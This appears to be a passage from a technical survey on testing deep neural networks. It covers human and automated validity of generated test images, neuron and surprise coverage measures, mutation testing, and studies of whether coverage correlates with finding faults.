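Riccio and Tonella used human assessors as well as automated validators to compare DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. Each tool generated 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. To limit the cost, every seed or starting class was a 5 in the digit tasks and a pizza in ImageNet. Two validators, SelfOracle and the one from Dola and colleagues, judged each image, as did two of 220 paid assessors, who could choose a class or say that the image showed none. The researchers dropped images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

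The validators accepted 84% of the images on average. The next table gives the human verdicts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
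| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Changed labels caused more false failures than unrecognisable images did. In the house-number tests, 90% of Sinvad's images were recognisable as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so only about eight of every 100 failures it reported were real. On MNIST, DLFuzz's faint noise kept images valid and preserved their labels, but the images were hardly new. The ImageNet figures are based on at most 20 pizza images per tool.

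The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have averaged about 88%. People rejected 95 images across all the tasks. The validator from Dola and colleagues caught 40 of these and SelfOracle caught 29, and most of the images they caught were DeepJanus's house numbers. On DeepXplore's digits, both validators accepted all 18 images that people rejected, and each rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people accepted.

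Slight noise in the background explains many of the wrong rejections. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so a VAE trained on them rebuilds a grey background badly, even though people barely notice the grey. On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted everything. Its photographs of a thousand kinds of object contain so many textures and edges that a VAE trained on them could rebuild almost any image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patches.

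### Why do the two studies disagree?

Using automated validators, Dola and colleagues found 42% of tests invalid, while Riccio and Tonella found 16%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of generators and datasets. Dola and colleagues studied only tools that change an image's pixels, including DeepConcolic, whose tests all failed validation. Riccio and Tonella left out DeepConcolic and added tools that search a latent space or edit a drawing. They also included ImageNet, where the validators rejected no tests.

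Where the studies overlap, their results are closer. Using the validator from Dola and colleagues, Riccio and Tonella found that 65% of DeepXplore's MNIST images and 63% of DLFuzz's were invalid. People rejected 19% of DeepXplore's images and none of DLFuzz's. So the 42% figure measures how often pixel-changing tools produce images outside the training distribution, as one VAE models it. It probably overstates how often they produce unrecognisable images.

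The human figures also have a weakness, because they exclude the house-number images on which the two assessors disagreed. These made up about a quarter to a third of the house-number images, which are small and blurred, and were probably the ones whose validity was hardest to judge.

### Style-based GANs and diffusion models

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which limits them to simple datasets. Recent tools use two other kinds of generative model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A style-based GAN such as StyleGAN controls shape and pose in its early layers and texture and lighting in its later ones. Mimicry, a test generator from 2025, uses StyleGAN to mix the latent codes of two classes until the classifier's prediction changes.

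Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple way to make Mimicry's images more believable. Truncation moves a latent code, w, towards the average code, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If one element of the code is 3 and its average is 1, then ψ = 0.6 moves it to 2.2. At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and smaller values of ψ give more typical images with less variety.

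For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images at which the classifier's answer changed, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its class. On MNIST, the share of valid images rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at ψ = 0.6. Diversity, measured as the average perceptual distance between valid images, fell from 0.194 to 0.152, but the yield, the share of starting points that led to a valid failure, doubled from 2.2% to 4.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, validity rose from 52% to 68% and the yield from 4.7% to 10.7%. With only 25 images per setting, the exact best value of ψ is uncertain, but the gain on MNIST, from 11 valid images to 20, is large.

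Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. They produce more detailed pictures than VAEs, but they are slow and hard to control. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that leaves the diffusion model fixed and attaches a trainable copy of part of it. HyNeA generates an image, runs the classifier on it, and measures how far the output is from a chosen wrong class and how much the image has changed. It then adjusts the attached network to reduce both, and repeats the process until the classifier's answer changes. It doesn't need a seed photograph because the diffusion model also generates the first image.

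Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, which evolves images by adding noise to a diffusion model's latent codes and recombining them. The results for ten ImageNet classes were:

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that changed the classifier's answer | 100% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Original object still present, according to people | 79% | 46% | 29% |
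| Realism, rated by people from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Diversity (variance of image features) | 0.18–0.19 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.15 |

Across three classifiers, HyNeA needed about 16 to 25 runs of the classifier per test, while Mimicry needed about 2,500. HyNeA took a minute or more for each image, however. On driving scenes, HyNeA changed all the detections it targeted. GIFTbench changed 72%, but its tests were slightly more diverse.

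HyNeA's 100% failure rate may be overstated. In about a fifth of the judgements, people did not confirm that the original object was still there, so some of the failures may be correct answers to a changed picture. The human evidence is also thin, with 20 usable responses and only fair agreement between raters, and GIFTbench could draw just two of the ten classes.

### Which feature caused the failure?

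A generator that changes lighting, shape and background together can expose a failure without revealing its cause. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which changes one feature at a time. It uses the image generator StyleGAN, whose 9,088 channels each control some visual attribute. Detect uses derivatives to find the channels that most affect the classifier's output, changes each of them separately, and keeps those that cause a large drop in confidence. A vision-language model then compares the images before and after each change, with the changed area marked, and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, adding or removing the glasses is relevant. Raising an eyebrow is irrelevant, so if it strongly affects the output, the classifier relies on something it should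 ignore.

A classifier can have this kind of fault even when its accuracy is high. Detect was used to test two classifiers that recognized glasses with 99.7% and 99.2% accuracy. Of the channels that repeatedly influenced the first classifier, 65% were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for the second, which reacted more to lighting and face shape.

Detect took about 1.3 seconds per test on this task, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and its images stayed closer to the originals (structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42, with a maximum of 1). Chen and colleagues report no human-judged validity rate for these images, and similarity is a weak substitute because a small change can remove a pair of glasses. They compared several vision-language models' verdicts with those of 69 people and found that the models had more difficulty deciding whether a feature was relevant than relabelling the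 images. Detect also counts a large fall in confidence as a fault even when the answer stays correct, so its results are not comparable with the failure rates above.

### Does the generator share the network's blind spots?

If nobody photographed the runway in snow, the taxiing network has never processed a snowy image, and a generative model trained on the same photographs has no examples from which to produce one. The tests will then miss the conditions in which the network is most likely to fail. A VAE validator could also reject real pictures of snow as invalid. Similarly, the validators rejected at least 99% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, which differed from the colour photographs in SVHN. People recognised 61% of the house numbers on which they agreed.

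One reply is to train the generator on more data than the network was trained on. Chen and colleagues started from StyleGAN models trained on large collections of faces, dogs and cars, then adapted them to each task with a few thousand images. They argue that a generator trained only on the network's own dataset would learn a narrower range of features. This is a reasonable answer for snow if the larger collection contains snow. However, they present the approach as common practice and did not measure how many extra failures it finds. HyNeA's driving tests also use a generator trained on broader data, Stable Diffusion, which was adapted to road scenes. Its ImageNet tests do not have this advantage because the diffusion model and the classifiers were trained on the same collection.

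Test inputs generated from a written model of the domain don't depend on training data. An engineer can add snow to a simulator even if no training photograph shows it. The tests are limited by what the engineer thinks of and how well the simulator renders it.

Dola and colleagues propose putting a detector in front of the network to return the missing error value e for unfamiliar inputs. Testers would then test the network only on familiar inputs, for which a generator trained on the same data is useful, and test the detector on a much wider range. This would be enough for an aircraft that can safely stop when the camera shows snow, but not for one that has to keep taxiing. It also requires a detector that works, and generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 can give higher probabilities to images of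 house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to pictures like those it was trained on.

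## What can be covered in a network that has no branches?

A program that runs a trained network multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, layer after layer, in the same order for every input. One test therefore covers nearly all the code, whether the input is a picture of a runway or an image of static.

Pei and colleagues measured code coverage on the 15 networks they used to evaluate DeepXplore, which included image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. One random input was enough to run every line of the Python code for most of the networks, and ten were enough for all 15. After a few tests of a network, a tester has no unexecuted code left to investigate.

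Symbolic execution also depends on branches. It runs a program on symbols instead of numbers, collects the conditions that lead to each branch, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. For the hand-written distance program, the conditions are x1 > x2 and x1 ≤ x2, so two inputs cover both paths. Concolic testing starts from a run on actual numbers, records the conditions that held, and reverses one of them to reach a different path. Byun counts concolic testing among the code-based techniques that the structure of a DNN makes obsolete.

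A tester could treat each ReLU as a branch, since a neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. But n neurons then allow up to 2ⁿ paths, which is about 5 × 10⁸⁰ for a network with 268 of them. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) avoids enumerating these paths by starting from a real input and recording which neurons pass their values on. While that pattern stays fixed, the network is a linear function, and a solver can quickly find a nearby input that meets some condition on a chosen neuron. The tester has to supply the condition because the code has no branches to take one from.

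Fuzzers have a similar limitation. An ordinary fuzzer changes inputs at random, keeps those that reach new code and reports crashes. A network given an altered photograph reaches no new code and rarely crashes. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) kept the fuzzing loop but replaced code coverage with six measures of neuron activity, and random bit changes with edits such as blurring and rotation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues, found 89 papers that use such measures to judge test suites, generate inputs or choose which inputs to label.

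### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the first of these measures in 2017. For a set of neurons N, a test suite T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but the text says "at least one".)

Neuron coverage treats neurons like program statements, because each neuron transforms the outputs of earlier neurons as a statement transforms the results of earlier statements. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the next layer, much like a statement that did not run. Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of inactive neurons with a network that distinguishes cars from faces and has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". Ordinary test pictures are unlikely to include a clown with a red nose, so testers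 would not notice if the network classified one as a car.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron, so these two pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the failure. Pei and colleagues also acknowledge that many neurons do not correspond to any nameable object or property.

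Some evidence suggests that neuron activations reflect what is in a picture. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. A test suite with more kinds of digits should therefore tend to cover more neurons.

In the two-neuron network that computes |x1 − x2|, the inputs (1, 0) give activations of 1 and 0, and the inputs (0, 1) give 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0, these two tests give 100% neuron coverage. They also give 100% coverage on the damaged version, whose first neuron computes ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), and both outputs are still correct. The inputs (5, 2) would reveal the fault, but a tester who stopped at full coverage would not try them.

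The threshold strongly affects the result. At 0.75, ten random inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons in the 15 networks. For this experiment, Pei and colleagues rescaled activations where necessary so that the lowest in each layer became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes layers comparable but discards the size of the activations. For the inputs (0.01, 0), the first neuron in the distance network outputs only 0.01, but rescaling raises this to 1, so the neuron counts as strongly active.

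### Dividing up each neuron's range

Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed finer measures based on each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training set, lowₙ and highₙ. Values between these limits form the neuron's major function region, and values outside them form its corner-case region.

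**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

This measure is meant to show whether tests exercise the whole range of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the distance network's training data gave each neuron a range from 0 to 1, and the tester cuts each range into four sections. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach only the lowest and highest section of each neuron, so they cover four of the eight sections, or 50%. Adding (0.3, 0), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) raises coverage to 100%. The damaged network also passes these tests, because one number in each pair is zero.

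**Neuron boundary coverage** and **strong neuron activation coverage** look for unusual behaviour outside the training range. If U is the number of neurons that at least one test pushes above highₙ, and L the number that at least one test pushes below lowₙ, then:

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

In the distance network, the inputs 5 and 2 raise the first neuron's output to 3, well above its range. Neither neuron's output can fall below 0, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

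**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. It is meant to show whether the tests exercise the most important neurons in each layer. A related measure counts **top-k neuron patterns**, the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. This measure can distinguish the clown from the face and the red car if the relevant neurons are among the top k.

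Ma and colleagues tried the measures on ordinary test images and on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For a digit classifier with 148 neurons, they obtained these results:

| Measure | 10,000 ordinary images | With 10,000 adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% |
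| Strong activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-1 coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 |

All the figures rose, but the second suite was also twice as large, and adding any 10,000 new images might have caused some of the increase.

These measures require more computing resources than neuron coverage. All except the top-k measures require running the network on the training data, which for ImageNet means more than 1.4 million images. Multisection coverage also requires tracking about 940 million sections for ResNet-50's 94,059 neurons when k = 10,000.

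The results are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test suite. One image gives each neuron one activation, so it can cover at most one section per neuron. Ma and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 5,000 ordinary images, which could cover at most half of each neuron's 10,000 sections, and measured 22.8% coverage. The same images produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns. When almost every image has its own pattern, a tester learns little more from counting patterns than from counting images.

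### A version of MC/DC for neurons

Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, with the earlier neuron as the condition that must change the outcome on its own and the later one as the decision. A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU leaves its value unchanged and negative if ReLU replaces it with zero. Two tests achieve sign-sign cover of a pair if:

- the earlier neuron changes sign between the tests
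- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign
- the later neuron changes sign

Sun and colleagues give an example with three neurons in one layer, here called A, B and C, and a neuron D in the next layer that computes 2A − 7B + C from their values after ReLU. The table shows the values before ReLU.

| Neuron | First test | Second test | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | changes |
| B | 0 | 2 | stays positive |
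| C | −0.1 | −1 | stays negative |
| D | 0.8 | −14 | changes |

The two tests cover the pair A and D, but they do not show that changing A alone changes D's sign. If only A had changed, D would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The value of −14 comes entirely from B, which rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. MC/DC usually keeps the other conditions fixed, but sign-sign cover fixes only their signs and lets their sizes vary.

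Sun and colleagues add three variants, because a small change to an image can change a network's answer without changing many signs. Value-sign cover requires a later neuron to change sign while no neuron in the earlier layer does. Sign-value cover requires the earlier neuron to change sign and the later one to change greatly in value while keeping its sign. Value-value cover requires large changes in value with no change of sign. The tester has to define what counts as a large change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign-value cover and to grow at least fivefold for value-value cover.

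Full sign-sign cover implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 if zero counts as active, since a neuron that changes sign must be positive in one of the two tests. It takes much more computation, though, because two adjacent layers of 100 neurons contain 200 neurons but 10,000 pairs. On small digit classifiers, the solver took between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds per call, so even one call per pair would take about two hours. Sun and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights leading into each neuron in the later layer, which leaves 1,000 pairs in this example. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples hardly changed.

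The generated suites covered 86.7% to 100% of pairs on ten digit classifiers, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. The solver was too slow for VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, so Sun and colleagues switched to a search guided by derivatives. They also grouped neurons and sampled 2,000 pairs of groups.

### How unfamiliar is an input to the network?

The measures above describe a whole test suite and give little guidance on whether to add a particular image. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, score each input by how much the network's activations differ from its activations on the training data. They call the list of activations for one input its activation trace.

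Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace:

LSA(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) = (1/m) × Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

Here α(x) is the new trace, the α(xᵢ) are the m training traces, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide. A trace far from all the training traces has low density and therefore high surprise.

Distance-based surprise works only for classifiers. It finds the closest training trace that the network puts in the same class as the new input, and measures the distance to it, dₐ. From that training trace, it then measures the distance to the closest trace in any other class, d_b. The surprise is the ratio:

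DSA(x) = dₐ / d_b

Suppose traces have only two activations. A new image that the network classifies as a 7 has the trace (3, 1), the closest training trace for a 7 is (3, 0), and the trace from another class closest to (3, 0) is (3, 4). The first two traces are 1 apart and the last two are 4 apart, so the surprise is 1/4, or 0.25. If the new image's trace were (0, 0), with the same closest training trace, the surprise would be 0.75.

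Kim and colleagues assess a whole test suite by dividing the surprise scores from 0 up to a chosen limit into equal buckets and calculating the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A good suite should include familiar, unusual and very unusual inputs. The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Kim and colleagues set the limit for likelihood-based surprise by hand, at 2,000 for a digit classifier and 5 for a steering network, so a coverage figure depends partly on that choice.

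The scores did identify difficult images, as accuracy fell when Kim and colleagues added more surprising images from the ordinary test sets. They also used ROC-AUC to measure how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones, where 50% means chance and 100% means perfect separation. For one kind of attack on the digit classifier, likelihood-based surprise reached 99.6% with one layer but only 38.0% with the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images looked less surprising than ordinary ones.

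Likelihood-based surprise takes too much computation to measure over all neurons, so the tester has to choose a layer and usually drops neurons whose activations hardly vary. Distance-based surprise can use the whole network, but it requires searching the stored training traces. Storing a full ResNet-50 trace for every ImageNet training image would take more than 500 gigabytes at four bytes per activation.

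### Mutation testing

Mutation testing can assess a test suite without a definition of coverage. In ordinary software, a test kills a mutant (a slightly altered copy of the program) if the original passes the test and the mutant fails it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, and a surviving mutant indicates a kind of fault that the tests might miss. The damaged distance network can serve as a mutant. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not kill it, even though they achieve full neuron coverage, but the input (5, 2) does.

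Mutating the training program with ordinary tools often makes it crash or produce an obviously bad network. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced 16 changes designed specifically for DNNs. Eight apply before training, such as giving some training images wrong labels, deleting or duplicating images, and removing a layer from the network. These resemble mistakes that developers could make, but each mutant requires a new training run. Pei and colleagues put the training time of VGG-16 at up to seven days on one graphics card, so 100 mutants could take nearly two years on that card.

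The other eight change a network that has already been trained, for example by adding random noise to its weights. *DeepMetis* (2021) notes that these mutants tend to take less computation because they need no retraining. They are harder to interpret as mistakes, since developers don't set the weights by hand. MuNN, another early tool, makes only changes of this kind, and *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) notes that some of MuNN's changes overlap with DeepMutation's.

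A large test set kills almost every mutant, because two slightly different networks will disagree on at least one of 10,000 images. The ordinary mutation score is then close to 100% and cannot distinguish good test sets from mediocre ones. For classifiers, Ma and colleagues count classes instead. A test kills class c of a mutant if the original correctly puts the test in class c and the mutant does not:

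Mutation score = (number of killed classes, summed over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If a test set kills three of ten classes in one mutant and five in another, the score is 8/20, or 40%. The ordinary score would be 100%, since the test set kills both mutants. Ma and colleagues also discard mutants that make too many errors, since any test set would expose them.

Retraining also makes a mutation's effect hard to isolate, because training usually begins with random weights and processes the examples in random order. Even two runs of the unchanged program produce networks that disagree on some images. If the original gets an image right and a retrained mutant gets it wrong, the cause may be the mutation or chance.

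One response is to retrain each mutant several times and estimate how often a test kills it. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) defines the killing probability of a test t as:

KP(t) = (1/n) × Σᵢ KIᵢ(t)

KIᵢ(t) is 1 if the test kills the i-th retrained copy and 0 otherwise. If a test kills 9 of 20 copies, the estimate is 0.45.

Turning such an estimate into a yes-or-no verdict can give inconsistent results. Suppose testers call a mutant killed when a test kills at least three of five trained copies. If the test has a 0.45 probability of killing each copy, about 41% of teams who trained five copies would report a kill. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) found that the verdicts of earlier statistical methods could also change with the set of trained copies. Their Bayesian method, which estimates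 the probability of a kill, gave more consistent decisions in tests with three models and eight kinds of mutation, but it still needs many trained copies.

### Language models and tools

Most of this work concerns image networks, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied four established neuron criteria and two recent ones to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The criteria cover single neurons, combinations of neurons within a layer and combinations across layers. One of the recent criteria, Neural Coverage, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. The models included BERT, which encodes text; GPT-2 and LLaMa, which generate it; and T5, which does both.

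A network's size limits which criteria are practical. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each, a common width in language models, contain almost 17 million pairs with one neuron from each layer. Ren and colleagues considered only criteria whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. They also needed models with published weights, since an outside tester cannot read the activations of a model that is available only through a company's website. A transformer computes its neurons again for every token, so a neuron has more chances to exceed a threshold in a long prompt than in a short one. Ren and colleagues found the criteria better at measuring variety than at exposing errors. They have released their code as LLMCoverageKit.

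For other networks, testers have long had to assemble separate research prototypes, some of which no longer run. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines many of the measures in one command-line program. It includes neuron coverage, the DeepGauge measures for single neurons, both kinds of surprise, and mutation before or after training. It also includes measures based on the inputs and on the borders between classes. ADEPT stores training ranges, activation traces and mutants for reuse, and reports how long each calculation took.

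For measures that need access to the network, ADEPT accepts only networks built with the Keras programming library. Kao and colleagues discuss the MC/DC-like criteria but do not list them among the measures ADEPT supports. For mutation testing, ADEPT reports the ordinary mutation score, so a large test set may score close to 100% for the reason Ma and colleagues gave in 2018.

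## Does higher neuron coverage mean better testing?

Measures of neuron activity rest on the testable assumption that, of two test suites with the same number of inputs, the one with higher coverage should find more faults. A tester cannot examine an inactive neuron to see what the tests missed, as they can with an unexecuted branch, so the case for neuron coverage depends heavily on the correlation between coverage and faults found.

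The suites being compared must be the same size because coverage and the number of failures found both increase as a tester adds images. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong. A random suite of 100 images will contain about 5 failures and a random suite of 1,000 about 50, and the larger suite will usually activate more neurons too. Coverage and failures would rise together even if coverage gave no information beyond suite size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues objected to fixing suite size in studies of ordinary programs, since testers add tests to reach uncovered code. Their objection has less force for a network, which has no uncovered code to reach and for which the cost of labels often determines the number of tests.

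A fault is harder to define in a neural network than in a hand-written program. A tester would count one wrong plus sign in the hand-written distance program as one fault, even though it causes failures on many inputs. A network has no such faulty line. Suppose one test suite reveals 40 failures, all of them 4s with closed tops that the network reads as 9s, while another reveals 12 failures with six different causes. Counting failures would rank the first suite higher, even though the second gives developers more to work on.

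### Adversarial examples as faults

Early studies of these measures, including the one by Ma and colleagues, mostly used adversarial examples as their faults.

In the short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argue that the fault-finding ability in such studies probably came from deliberately searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage. In their exploratory experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the small regions that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse.

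The criteria are too coarse to reliably expose adversarial failures. If a section of a neuron's range contains both an ordinary image and an adversarial one, a tester can cover the section with the ordinary image and miss the failure. The criteria are also too fine for judging tests that use ordinary photographs, because a few thousand photographs leave many of a neuron's 10,000 sections empty, however well the network handles photographs. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that when Li and colleagues used only natural images, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified images in it.

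### What happens when a search tries to raise coverage?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately and measured the effect on the tests. They started with two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that favours evenly spread activations. For one of the attacks, the search minimises:

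attack loss + size of the change + λ × unevenness of activations, summed over the layers

The attack loss falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. The new term pulls the neurons in each layer towards their average activation, which pushes some inactive neurons over the coverage threshold. A larger λ gives the new term more weight.

By varying λ, the attack, the layers and other settings, the researchers produced 2,095 suites with more than 200,000 images in total, or about 100 per suite. They used six classifiers and two steering networks. Besides the share of successful attacks, they measured how natural the images looked, using automatic scores, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the possible answers. A suite that made a digit classifier answer "8" every time would score badly on evenness. For each property they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

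| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Evenly spread outputs | 3 | 21 |

Higher coverage therefore usually did not come with better tests, and often came with worse ones. This may be partly because the search has conflicting objectives. If it can change the pixels only slightly, changes that even out the activations may leave less room for changes that fool the network. So the experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about test suites that people collected without trying to raise it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly don't call neuron coverage useless, but warn specifically against using it as the objective for generating tests.

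### Grouping failures into faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues come closest to testing the original assumption in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021). They used natural images, kept the test suites at a fixed size and counted groups of similar failures instead of single failures.

To form the groups, they ran each network on its training and test images and collected every image it misclassified. They described each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, another image network, and added the correct class and the class the network predicted. They then used one algorithm to reduce these descriptions to fewer dimensions and another to find dense clusters, and counted each cluster as one fault. For one digit classifier, 9,270 misclassified images produced 85 clusters. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the number of clusters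 ranged from 85 to 187.

If the images in a cluster all fail for the same reason, training on some of them should help with the rest. The researchers checked this for the ten largest clusters of two networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They added 85% of a cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original networks had misclassified all these images. After retraining, the two networks classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Images in the same cluster therefore tend to fail for related reasons, but the clusters are not fully distinct. Some of the improvement on other clusters may also come from retraining itself. The smaller clusters had too few images to check this way.

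Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted how many clusters each suite touched. They compared this count with seven coverage measures: neuron coverage, four DeepGauge measures and coverage based on the two kinds of surprise. They also compared it with geometric diversity, which depends only on the images. If V is a table with one row of VGG-16 features per image, the geometric diversity of suite S is:

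G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two images and two features, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so the diversity is 1. The rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) point in nearly the same direction and span an area of 0.1, so the diversity is 0.01. Two identical rows give a diversity of 0. The measure does not require running the network under test, but it is always 0 for a suite with more images than features.

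The next table gives the results for one of the CIFAR-10 networks as Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

| Images per suite | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage | Top-k neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
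| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

With 60 suites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. Top-k coverage reached that level at three suite sizes for this network, but at none for the clothing classifier or one of the two digit classifiers. For that digit classifier, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200. The researchers made 35 comparisons per network for the coverage measures, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Geometric diversity was much steadier, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39 for this network, both digit classifiers and the clothing classifier.

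These correlations are still weak. If the scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.3 means that the more diverse of two suites touches more clusters about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The comparison may also favour diversity, because VGG-16 supplied the features for both the diversity score and the clusters. To check whether diverse suites simply touch more clusters of any kind, the researchers clustered all the test images, including those the networks classified correctly. Suites that touched more of these clusters did not contain more faults, which reduces the concern but does not remove it. The result also depends on the counting method, since neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the number of single failures in preliminary experiments. The networks were also weak by current standards. The digit classifiers were 84.5%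 and 87.9% accurate, whereas good ones exceed 99%, and the failures of a good classifier may form different groups.

### Robustness is a different question

Some studies that critics cite against neuron coverage test whether it correlates with robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when someone changes the input slightly. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong and colleagues trained 100 networks and measured the coverage that the original test sets achieved on each. They compared coverage with two robustness measures, including CLEVER, which estimates how much an input can change before the network's answer might change. Neuron coverage correlated with CLEVER at −0.16 to −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. The only positive correlation, between strong neuron activation coverage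 and CLEVER on CIFAR-10, was weak.

Defenders of coverage can reasonably object that this experiment varies the network and keeps the tests fixed, while a tester wants to compare test suites on one network. Running one suite on 100 ordinary programs and recording the coverage would not show which programs were well written either. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether coverage identifies good test suites.

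Dong and colleagues also retrained networks, which is closer to what a developer would do, and found that networks whose coverage increased did not necessarily become more robust. This counts against using coverage to choose training examples, but a test suite can still be good at finding faults even if retraining on it does not fix them. Most of the coverage criteria, except boundary coverage, correlated with one another. This may be the most useful result for testers, because reporting five of the correlated measures may add little information beyond reporting one.

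### Neural Coverage

Another reply is that the early criteria were crude and better ones may work. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that the existing criteria correlated little with the quality of test suites. They listed eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it should use exact activations instead of thresholds, account for how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose. They presented their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), at a software engineering conference in 2023.

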